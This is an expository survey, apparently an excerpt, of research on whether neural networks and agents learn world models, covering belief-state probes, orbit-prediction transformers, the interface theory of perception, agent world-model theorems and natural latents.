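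The way a transformer computes its output may contribute to this preference. It adds up a score for each symbol and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so adding scores corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Separate sets of numbers can therefore easily contribute to the same prediction. In these sources, the belief about each part corresponds to exactly one set of next-symbol probabilities, so the experiment shows how the networks organise predictive information but can't distinguish beliefs about the source from predictions of the next symbol.

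Two other experiments from 2026 found similar results. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two processes that respond to each other's outputs, and reports that transformers trained on the combined data represent a separate, linearly readable belief for each process. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) deliberately limited their network by passing the activity of 500 fixed, randomly connected units through only ten trainable ones. The network predicts the next input from sources whose true state has three dimensions. As it learned, the information in the ten units became more closely aligned with the true state.

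### Language models that meet a new source

The networks described so far were trained on a single source. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six openly available language models with up to 9 billion parameters on sources that were almost certainly not in their training data. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov process, and the models had to infer the pattern from the prompt alone. The researchers used 40 processes, 30 of which they had designed themselves.

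The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. A linear map could recover the correct beliefs from the residual stream at the last 5,000 positions, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process. R² was very low for shuffled or random beliefs. The largest model's actual predictions were typically only about as good as those from a simple table based on the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, the internal layers contained enough information to make better predictions than the final output.

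Balcells and colleagues also changed the part of the residual stream that held the beliefs. The model predicted about as well as usual when they inserted the correct belief, but much worse when they inserted an unrelated one. This is evidence that the models use the beliefs, which the 2024 experiment left open. But the researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often a language model would do the same with an arbitrary source.

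### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, and could predict their positions well. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also explained much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits makes the same advance from prediction to an underlying law.

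Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The network received the coordinates of each body at regular intervals, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and learned to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

To find out what lay behind these predictions, Vafa and colleagues designed an "inductive bias probe". A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when a small amount of data fits many of them. If a network has learned that the world has certain states, then it should assume that a new quantity depends on those states. The probe works in four steps:

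1. The experimenter specifies the states that the network is supposed to have learned.
2. A program makes up many small data sets, in each of which the output is some function of the state.
3. The experimenter trains a separate copy of the network on each data set.
4. The experimenter compares the copies' predictions for new inputs. Inputs that lead to the same state should get the same prediction, and inputs that lead to different states should usually get different ones.

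The simplest test world is a row of five positions, where an agent starts at position 1 and moves left, moves right or stays. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a network that tracks position should give them the same output on any new task. The probe has separate scores for respecting states and for telling them apart, because a network that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on the first. A score of 1 is perfect on either measure, and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for telling them apart. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

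The state of an orbit is each planet's mass, relative position and relative velocity. Vafa and colleagues made 100 data sets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a linear function of the state. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

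They also trained the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the observations, but its predictions were poor. They then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fit its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five didn't include distance. It found Newton's law every time when applied to the oracle's predictions.

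The five formulas are weaker evidence than they look, because an orbit in the simulation carries almost no information about the planet's mass. The simulation ignores the planets' pull on one another, and the sun barely moves. Even a network that had learned Newton's law perfectly would have struggled to give the force. But this doesn't explain all the failures. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses. The target then depends only on the planet's distance and direction from the sun, apart from a scale factor for each orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals the masses, and the program still found a wrong formula, in which the force falls off exponentially with distance.

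### Newton from two positions, Kepler from a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the design of Vafa's network caused the failure. The network treated the 7,000 possible values of a coordinate as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn that neighbouring values are close together, and it learned this only roughly. The best linear map from its symbols to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network without an accurate representation of space can't calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

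Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to correct for errors in its input. It then predicted orbits well, but a linear map still couldn't recover the force precisely. What changed this was the number of past positions the network could see:

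| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two successive positions give the current position and velocity, which is all that Newton's laws require, but they are too few to fit an ellipse. A network given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse and follow the curve. The tighter limit on memory, two positions instead of a hundred, therefore produced variables closer to the physical law. The network with the longer input predicted better, however, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

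A planet's position and velocity in a plane take four numbers. The ellipse's size, elongation and orientation take three, and the planet's place along it is the fourth. Because the sun's pull is always the same in these simulations, either set can be calculated from the other if the direction of travel is known, so describing the Newtonian state this way loses no information. The two networks seem to have favoured different variables for the same state. Newton's variables are better for new problems, such as a planet with two suns, where the orbits are no longer ellipses.

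Liu and colleagues read the force out of their networks but didn't train them on a new task, so they haven't shown that the two-position network would pass Vafa's test. Their result for force may also be easier to get than it seems. A planet's acceleration is roughly the difference between its next step and its last one, divided by the square of the time interval. This is a weighted sum of three positions: the two the network takes as input and the one it predicts. A linear map should therefore recover much of the force from any network that holds all three, however it computes the third.

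### Information that is present and information that gets used

The belief-state experiments and the orbit experiments seem to give conflicting answers about whether networks learn the process behind their data because they test different things. Reading a quantity out of a network shows that the information is there. For beliefs, some success is nearly guaranteed, since a belief is a function of the past symbols, and a powerful enough method could calculate it from any network that keeps a copy of its input. This is why researchers insist on linear maps, which can do little of the calculation themselves. Even so, Vafa and colleagues object that a network may contain several descriptions of the state, and that reading one out doesn't show which the network uses. Balcells and colleagues changed the beliefs inside a language model, which answers this objection for the task the model is already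 doing.

Training the network on a new task shows whether further learning builds on the state. A failure doesn't prove that the state is absent, because a hundred examples may lead the network to another feature that fits them just as well.

Results on the two tests can differ widely, as they do for Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles on a grid of 64 squares. Earlier researchers had found that they could read the board out of networks trained only on lists of moves. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on such lists, and it named a legal move about 90% of the time. But it scored no better on their probe for respecting the board (0.70) than the same network without any training (0.71), and it scored worse than the untrained network at telling boards apart (0.62 compared with 0.84).

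Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello networks instead used a coarse-graining of the board. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves. This macrostate is enough to determine which moves are legal next, but not which are legal after that, because boards that allow the same moves now can allow different ones two turns later.

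That is surprising if networks keep whatever they will need for later predictions, as the results from the random-bit source suggested. The two findings may be compatible. In the network trained on the random-bit source, no single layer held all the distinctions, and those that didn't affect the next symbol were hard to find in the last layer. A new task that builds mainly on the last layer would then use the coarser grouping, even if earlier layers held the finer one. Neither study tested this explanation.

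The tests also differ in what they can show about a deeper ontology. A good linear fit supports the claim that a network holds a state of knowledge about its source, but not that it has found the machine that produced the data. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that infinitely many hidden Markov processes can generate the same symbols, and they expect a network to match the smallest. The output of the simple nonunifilar source could also come from a machine that counts the 1s since the last 0 and, after n of them, emits a 0 with probability n/(2n + 2). A network trained on that machine's output would receive the same data, so a linear map might still read out perfect beliefs about A and B, two states that the machine doesn't have.

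## A forager with a one-bit sensor

Researchers trained the networks in the previous case to predict their data. Natural selection instead favours animals whose senses lead them to act well, and a sensor can do that while giving a distorted picture of the world. A forager that senses one bit about each place it might feed is enough to show this.

Each patch of ground has a water level from 1 to 9, with all nine levels equally likely. The forager's food plants grow best with a moderate amount of water, so levels 1 to 9 yield 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of food. The forager comes to two patches with independent water levels and can feed at one. It picks the one with the better sensor reading, or picks at random if the readings match.

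A forager that chooses at random gets 25/9, or about 2.78 units, on average. If its sensor splits low levels from high ones, the best cutoff is between 2 and 3. The high levels then yield 3.14 units on average and the low ones 1.5. At least one of the two patches is high in 77 of 81 cases, so the forager averages (77 × 3.14 + 4 × 1.5)/81, or about 3.06 units. A sensor that separates levels 3–7 from the rest does better. Those levels yield 3.8 units on average, and at least one patch is in that range in 65 of 81 cases, so the forager averages about 3.35 units.

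No other one-bit sensor beats this. The gain over chance is the fraction of levels marked "good" times how far their average payoff exceeds 2.78. Marking a level "good" raises that product if the level pays more than 2.78 and lowers it otherwise, so the best sensor marks exactly the levels that pay 3 or more. A forager that knew both levels exactly would earn 3.52, so the two one-bit readings provide 77% of the possible gain.

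A reading of "bad" covers levels 1, 2, 8 and 9, so the forager loses the order of the levels and can't tell the driest patches from the wettest. A sensor that splits 1–4 from 5–9 conveys just as much information about the level, 0.99 bits, but it is far less useful for choosing where to eat and earns the forager only 2.90.

### Perception as an interface

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash argue in *The interface theory of perception* (2015) that human perception works in a similar way. They compare it to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful because they hide how the machine works. Two files in one folder, for example, may be stored in quite different places on the disk. In *Conscious agent networks* (2017), Fields, Hoffman and colleagues describe the perceived world, including space, time, objects and causes, as a kind of virtual machine that bears no law-like relation to whatever implements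 it. This is a stronger claim than saying that the senses leave things out.

One argument for the theory, from Hoffman and Singh (2012), is that a payoff depends on the organism, its state and the action it is taking, as well as on the world. For example, a patch that is too wet for the forager may suit a frog.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated evolution. Fields and colleagues cite evolutionary games that Mark, Marion and Hoffman published in 2010, in which organisms tuned only to payoffs outcompeted those that perceived the true structure of their environment. *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* (Hoffman, Singh and Mark, 2013) also discusses genetic algorithms, which can produce strategies absent from the starting population.

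*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes how the genetic algorithms work. The world has eleven ordered levels of a resource, and each organism sees every level as either red or green. The first organisms have random colourings. Organisms that gather higher payoffs are more likely to leave offspring, which inherit the colouring with occasional mutations. When the payoffs are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, an interface colouring gives one colour to the middle five levels, which pay more than average, and the other colour to the three levels at each end. Colourings of this kind took over, and those that split low levels from high ones nearly died out.

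These simulations support the claim that selection can favour a sensor that loses the order of the levels. They are weaker evidence that perception bears no law-like relation to the world. Each level always produces the same colour, so the colour is a coarse-graining of the level and can be derived from the level and the colouring. But knowing the level and the laws of physics isn't enough to work out which colouring is best. That also depends on the payoffs, just as the best memory for the one-particle engine depended on the shape of its divider.

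### Fitness Beats Truth

Prakash and colleagues turned the result into a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). They compare two strategies for using the same percept. The truth strategy estimates the most probable state of the world and acts on its payoff. The fitness-only strategy acts on the average payoff over all the states that could have produced the percept. They prove that the fitness-only strategy does consistently better, and that its advantage grows with the number of possible percepts.

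Suppose a red patch is at level 5 with probability 0.4 and at levels 1 and 9 with probability 0.3 each, while a green patch is always at level 3. The truth strategy takes the red patch to be at level 5, expects 5 units and picks it. But red patches pay 2.6 on average, so the fitness-only strategy picks green and earns 3.

The truth strategy loses because it discards its uncertainty. A third strategy could keep the probabilities of all the levels and use them to calculate the average payoff. It would also pick green, and it represents the world more fully than either of the others. The theorem therefore counts against acting on a single best guess, not against representing the world. Prakash and colleagues started from the assumption that perception infers states of the world, which they took from the accounts they were criticising. Someone who holds such an account can accept the theorem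 and give up only the single best guess.

Fields and colleagues also report that fitness-only organisms win in "all but a measure-zero subset of environments". This depends on how one counts environments. If nine different payoffs are assigned to nine levels at random, only 2 of the 362,880 possible arrangements rise or fall steadily, so the true order of the levels almost never matches the order of their payoffs. Real payoffs are less scattered. Berke and colleagues observe that an organism would gain nothing by perceiving a dimension if its payoffs were unrelated to position along it.

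Other critics object that the theorem and the simulations consider only one payoff function. The philosopher Manolo Martínez considered several in "Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth" (2019), which offers a family of counterexamples to the interface theory. Barton Anderson objected in 2015 that animals must also regulate their own condition. In Dalla Riva's account of the objection in *Between Interface and Truth* (2026), an animal can learn from an interface that a level is wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low. A forager at a bad patch might want to move towards wetter or drier ground, but its sensor gives the same reading in a desert and in a swamp.

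### A second goal

Hoffman and Singh considered organisms with several goals. They saw no principled reason why more goals should make perception more truthful, but left the question open until someone built detailed models.

Suppose half of the forager's trips are for food, as before, and half are for drinking water. The payoff for water rises steadily from 1 at level 1 to 5 at level 9. The forager knows which it needs on each trip, but its sensor works the same way for both.

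| What the sensor separates | Earnings on food trips | Earnings on water trips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.78 | 3.00 | 2.89 |
| 3–7 from the rest | 3.35 | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| 1–2 from 3–9 | 3.06 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| 1–3 from 4–9 | 3.04 | 3.50 | 3.27 |

The best sensor for food is useless for water, because its two groups hold the same amount of water on average. The best sensor for both goals splits levels 1–3 from 4–9 (or, equally well, 1–6 from 7–9), which preserves the order of the levels. But if fewer than 47% of trips are for water, the best sensor still groups level 9 with the lowest levels, or level 1 with the highest.

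Berke and colleagues tested the idea in simulations like the earlier ones. They excluded payoffs that rise or fall steadily, like those for water, because these trivially favour a truthful ordering. Each organism made 100 choices per generation, each using a payoff curve drawn from a fixed set. They called a colouring veridical, or true to the world, if a single cut separated red from green, which holds for only about 1% of colourings. The most common colouring at the end was veridical in 8% of simulations when the set contained one curve, 12% when it contained five, and 97% when it contained 2,000. Two curves were enough to favour veridical colourings if they differed sufficiently. A veridical colouring was the most common in 91% of simulations when the two curves overlapped by about half, and in all of them when the overlap was about a tenth.

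"Veridical" is a modest standard here. With 2,000 curves, the usual winner put five levels in one group and six in the other. An organism with that colouring knows roughly which half of the range a level is in and nothing more. More goals restored the order of the levels, but the summary remained very lossy.

The argument also requires a sensor that can't change with the goal. Berke and colleagues point to visual illusions, which persist even when people know they are illusions, but acknowledge that psychologists still dispute how far goals can alter perception. A forager that could change sensors between trips would use the 3–7 sensor for food and one that separates 1–4 from 5–9 for water. It would average 3.45 instead of 3.27, and having two goals would no longer make either sensor more truthful. Two fixed bits per patch would allow the same specialisation.

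Even when the sensor is fixed, a second goal need not favour preserving the order of the levels. Suppose the forager also wants to avoid rivals, which gather where the food is best, so that the payoffs across the levels are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This goal is the opposite of the food goal, but the 3–7 sensor is best for both. The forager can use the same reading to find a good patch when it wants to eat and a bad one when it wants to avoid rivals. Averaging the two goals would hide this, because every level would then have a payoff of 3 and no sensor would seem useful. Berke's team generated payoff curves by choosing the position and sharpness of a peak, so they probably never tested a goal like this one.

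Dalla Riva gives a more exact condition. He measures how well a fixed sensor lets an agent estimate its payoffs across all its tasks. Merging two levels adds no error if they have the same payoff on every task, but it does if their payoffs differ on any task with a real chance of occurring. When the only goal is food, levels 1 and 9 can share a reading, and so can 2 and 8, 3 and 7, and 4 and 6, so five readings are enough. Adding the water goal raises the number to nine, while adding the goal of avoiding rivals instead leaves it at five. A new task can never reduce the number of readings needed. If the sensor has fewer readings than its tasks require, the best one keeps the distinctions that matter most, given how often each task occurs and how much is at stake. This is closely related to the information bottleneck.

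Dalla Riva's paper is a single-author preprint, but anyone can check this part by hand. It explains why both sides of the debate got the results they did. An agent with one goal can merge states that yield the same reward, but an agent with varied goals usually can't. Neither agent has to represent distinctions that none of its goals depend on.

### A world model in an agent's choices

So far, the forager has made one choice and received its payoff at once. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that pursue goals over many steps. They prove that if such an agent is competent at enough goals, its choices contain an accurate model of its environment.

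The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. Each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and later another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent uses a fixed policy to choose each action based on the goal and what has happened so far.

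The proof works by inferring the agent's model from its choices between incompatible plans. Suppose a bare patch regrows overnight with probability 0.3. Someone tells the forager to turn left or right and then spend 100 nights beside bare patches. It succeeds by turning left if at most k of the patches regrow, or by turning right if more than k do. A perfectly competent forager turns right for every k up to 29 and left from 30 onwards. An observer who tries each value of k and watches only the first turn can therefore infer that the probability is about 0.3.

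Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem includes a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. The observer's estimate of a transition probability P is then wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 reveals the probability to within about 0.02 at depth 10,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the limit at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 is nearly five times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

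Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal while its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities.

They tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. But the error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed low. Good average performance therefore seems to be enough for the method to work, at least in a small environment.

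The theorem shows that an observer can calculate a model from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows. Such a model also doesn't have to contain any deeper law. The network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law of gravity could have provided accurate transition estimates.

The theorem also takes the states as given. If the goals refer to the nine water levels, the agent's policy must contain information about how the levels change. Goals about individual water molecules would require information about the molecules, so an agent that can't model how they move can't be reliably competent at long goals about them. This gives a small agent a reason to pursue goals about macrostates. But the proof assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action,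 so the macrostates' dynamics must be closed in this sense.

### When the agent can't see the state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn when it sees only part of its environment, as every embedded agent does. Several papers from 2026 address this question.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for every choice between two plans would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that the extended theorem holds when the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same to it.

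As Cifuentes explains, this is less impressive than it sounds. The goals in his proof refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. After its first choice, it can do no better than wander at random until the required events have occurred, because it isn't penalised for taking a long time. It uses its knowledge only for that first choice, and someone must have given it the transition probabilities or trained it with feedback about states it can't see. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, the forager with the 3–7 sensor has no reason to learn the difference between dry and wet if its goal is stated in terms of "good" and "bad" readings.

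*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this problem by asking the agent to bet on its own future observations. Suppose two patches look equally bare, but the forager ate at one yesterday and at the other a week ago. The chance of regrowth by morning is 20% for the first and 80% for the second. A forager that remembers its visits can win 80% of its bets at both patches. If its memory treats the two histories alike, it will win only half of its bets on average, however it bets. To keep its average failure low, an agent must therefore remember differences in its past that change the right bet.

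It doesn't force the agent to know the hidden process. Nayebi notes that different hidden dynamics can produce identical behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. An observer may not even be able to recover the predicted probabilities, since an agent offered even odds should make the same bet whether an event has a 60% or a 90% chance. To recover them, the observer has to offer the agent the same bet against lotteries with many different odds. No result of this kind can show that an agent must keep a distinction that its tasks never test.

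In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), the agent is not told which task or environment it is in, so any model of the world must be in its memory of its own history. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) considers agents that are competent at achieving only some of the outcomes they might intend. Their policies contain a partial world model that covers the actions relevant to those outcomes.

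Nayebi also shows that two agents must group their histories into the same macrostates if both do almost perfectly on the same set of bets and neither remembers more than the bets require. Their memories then differ only in how they label the macrostates. This is not guaranteed for two foragers that bet on different things, such as food and water.

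## Translating between two models of the same world

Agents that remember more than their bets require can make the same predictions from very different models. One agent may then want to know whether another's latent variables correspond to anything in its own model.

Suppose Alice and Bob watch someone flip a coin 2,000 times. Alice thinks the coin has a fixed chance of landing heads, called its bias, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Bob thinks the results come from an urn that starts with one heads ball and one tails ball. For each flip, someone draws a ball at random, reports it, and puts it back with another of the same kind. If the first 1,000 flips include 600 heads, the urn then holds 601 heads balls out of 1,002, so Bob gives the next flip a 601/1,002 chance of heads. Alice averages over all possible biases, weighting each by its probability given those 1,000 flips,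 and gets the same fraction. They agree on the probability of every possible sequence, even though neither the bias nor the urn appears in both models.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. Their answer depends on two properties, mediation and redundancy.

### Mediation and redundancy

For someone who doesn't know the bias, the first and second thousand flips each carry about 3.9 bits of information about the other, since 600 heads in the first half suggest roughly 600 in the second. A variable mediates between the halves if, once it is known, the first half provides no further information about the second. The bias does this, and so do the contents of Bob's urn after flip 1,000, because the first half can affect the second only through them.

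A variable is redundant if either half alone determines it. The exact bias isn't redundant, because a thousand flips of a roughly fair coin estimate it with a standard error of about 0.016. A rounded version comes closer. If Alice records only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias, her uncertainty starts at 3.3 bits, and either half reduces it to about 0.31 bits on average. The urn's contents aren't redundant, since the second half doesn't reveal exactly how many heads were in the first.

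Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that has both properties a natural latent. Alice's rounded bias is only roughly a natural latent, because rounding leaves about 1 of the 3.9 shared bits unexplained. Finer rounding would explain more but would make the variable harder to determine from one half. With a million flips in each half, she could use bands about thirty times narrower with much the same errors. The shared information would rise to about 8.9 bits, so the errors would be smaller relative to it.

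Wentworth and Lorell use temperature as one of their examples. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives a good estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, distant chunks are nearly independent. This restates the territory-first view of the gas in terms that also apply to coins.

### The natural latents theorem

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in the two halves, and that each agent's latent variable mediates between the halves. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating variable he chooses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

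The proof is short when both properties hold exactly. Suppose Alice's variable is either "low" or "high", and someone who knows Bob's variable can't tell which.

1. Alice's variable is redundant, so the first half reveals its value and so does the second. The two halves must always agree.
2. Bob's variable mediates, so the halves are independent once it is fixed. If both values were still possible, the first half would sometimes indicate "low" while the second indicated "high". If they were equally likely, the halves would disagree half the time.
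3. The halves never disagree, so Bob's variable must leave only one value possible. Alice's variable is therefore a function of his.

To prove that redundancy is necessary, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob could use the first half as his latent variable. This mediates trivially, because someone who already knows the first half can't learn anything more about it from the second. Alice's variable would have to be a function of the first half. Bob could equally use the second half, so her variable must be a function of each half separately, which is what redundancy means. If both agents use natural latents, each variable is a function of the other, so the variables differ only in their labels.

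When only Alice's variable is natural, the guarantee covers translation from Bob's variable to hers, but not the reverse. Bob can estimate her rounded bias from the share of heads balls in his urn. But even someone who knew the exact bias would lack about 5.6 of the 10 bits needed to specify the urn's contents, because a coin with a given bias can produce many different numbers of heads.

Anyone can derive the urn's contents after flip 1,000 by counting the results so far. The contents are a lossy summary of those results, because they don't preserve the order, but they are sufficient for predicting the second half. Alice's exact bias isn't a function of the flips, so it can't be a lossy summary of them. Someone might be able to settle whether the coin has a bias by examining it, but not from the 2,000 results.

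When the properties hold only approximately, the guarantee weakens gradually. Let ε_med be the number of shared bits that Bob's variable does not explain, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty that either half leaves about Alice's variable. Bob's variable then leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about hers.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this bound with Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records the median result, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often. A second batch of 1,000 flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that record, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The bias explains all the correlation between the batches, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the record. For Alice's ten bands and Bob's urn, the bound is 0.62 bits, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.31.

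The theorem also works with more than two observations, but the error bound grows as observations are added. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones. For example, a group of a thousand coin flips gives a good estimate of the coin's bias, which a single flip reveals very little about.

### What the agents must already agree on

The agents must divide what they see into the same two parts and assign the same probabilities to them, but the rest of their models can differ. Wentworth (2024) warned in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that the results can fail when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

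Suppose Alice thinks that two strings of 1,000 bits are independent coin tosses, while Bob thinks there is a 1% chance that the second is a copy of the first. For any two strings that differ, Bob's probability is 99% of Alice's, so they could see dozens of such pairs without finding much reason to prefer one model. Bob needs a latent variable that encodes whether the second string is a copy and, if so, of what. This variable contains about 10 bits on average and is a natural latent to within 0.08 bits. Alice needs no latent variable, so nothing in her model corresponds to Bob's.

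Agents with different computing budgets often make different predictions, as the networks trained on rule 54 did. The theorem doesn't cover a small agent and a much larger one unless they predict the relevant observations equally well. Such equal performance may be common for everyday objects, which people already predict accurately, and less common where a better model would be most useful.

The theorem also doesn't limit how much computation translation takes. Bob could store the bias in encrypted form and decrypt it whenever he made a prediction. Alice's variable would still be a function of his, but an outsider who could read Bob's variable but not his key would have no efficient way to compute Alice's, just as with the encrypted Life grid. Wentworth and Lorell promise translation only "in principle", and say that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

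Many pairs of observations have no natural latent worth translating. In the exact case, one exists only if both observations contain the same quantity and are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents will often use natural latents when they exist. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it would suit an agent with a narrow channel between its observations and its predictions. It can also be read from several places, which would help an agent that has to cope with missing inputs. These are reasons to expect agents to share some concepts, but the theorem doesn't prove that they will.

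### Removing the noise from a latent variable

In earlier work, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy. It requires only that someone who has seen one half would learn nothing more about the latent variable from the other half, even if the variable's exact value remains uncertain. They call a mediator with this property a stochastic natural latent. If either half alone determines the mediator, they call it a deterministic natural latent. Alice's exact bias comes closer to meeting the weaker standard. No finite number of flips can determine all its digits, but after the first thousand flips, another thousand add only about half a bit of information about it.

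A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (Wentworth and Lorell, August 2025) gave a more familiar example. Suppose a room's temperature determines how likely your mirror is to be foggy and how likely you are to have goose pimples. Once you have looked at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking your skin, but you still don't know what the temperature is. Wentworth replied that the deterministic version would probably record only whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. Another commenter noted that this works only if the threshold for goose pimples is at nearly the same temperature as the threshold for fog.

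*$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) offered a prize for a proof that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too. A comment on the post gives the intuition. If the observations determine the first bit of a latent variable but leave the later bits almost random, dropping the later bits loses little.

Proving this in general was much harder. The post of August 2025 claimed a proof, but *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes how Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a fatal flaw in it while trying to improve its error bound. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) repaired the faulty step for a different measure of error, but not for the original one. In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof in *Redux*. He had used language models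 to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A reader who had independently written out the conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof establishes that version too.

The new theorem limits the total error of the best deterministic latent to 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Contributors to the discussion soon reported proofs that lower this factor to 698 and then 96. Another contributor reported that it can't be lower than about 1.948. Lorell's experiments suggest that the true value is around 2.

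Even the improved guarantee is uninformative for the coin. The exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits. Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that a constant is always a trivial deterministic latent. Its only error is the information that the two halves share, which is 3.9 bits here. The theorem becomes informative when the stochastic error is a very small fraction of the shared information.

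A commenter hoped for a stronger result, in which the deterministic latent also mediates at least as well as the stochastic one. A counterexample written by Claude, which is easy to check by hand, shows that this is false. In it, two bits match 90% of the time, and a stochastic latent reveals the first bit one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. This latent explains 1% of the correlation and has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. A constant latent explains none of the correlation, so it mediates worse than the stochastic one. Any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much. Revealing the first bit less often makes this ratio arbitrarily large.

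### Organising many concepts

A natural latent puts everything the observations share into one variable, but most models contain many concepts that each apply to only part of the world. Sam Eisenstat's "Condensation: a theory of concepts" (2025) studies how to organise information so that it is efficient to use. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep the answers in notebooks, and each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer. A visitor asks all their questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged for any of them. The less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the more efficient the system is.

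In *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner (2026) gives an example small enough to calculate. A coin toss picks animals or tools as the topic. A separate toss then picks each of three words, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The whole sequence contains 4 bits, one for the topic and one for each word.

| How the notebooks store the words | Bits read for words 1 and 2 | Bits read for all three words |
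|---|---|---|
| Each word in full | 4 | 6 |
| The topic once, plus one bit for each word | 3 | 4 |
| Word 1 in full, and a topic notebook tagged only for words 2 and 3 | 4 | 5 |

The second arrangement is the best because, for every set of questions, the number of bits the clerk fetches equals the information in the answers. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. If everything were in one notebook, the clerk would still fetch 4 bits for all three words, but would also have to fetch all 4 bits for a single word, instead of 2.

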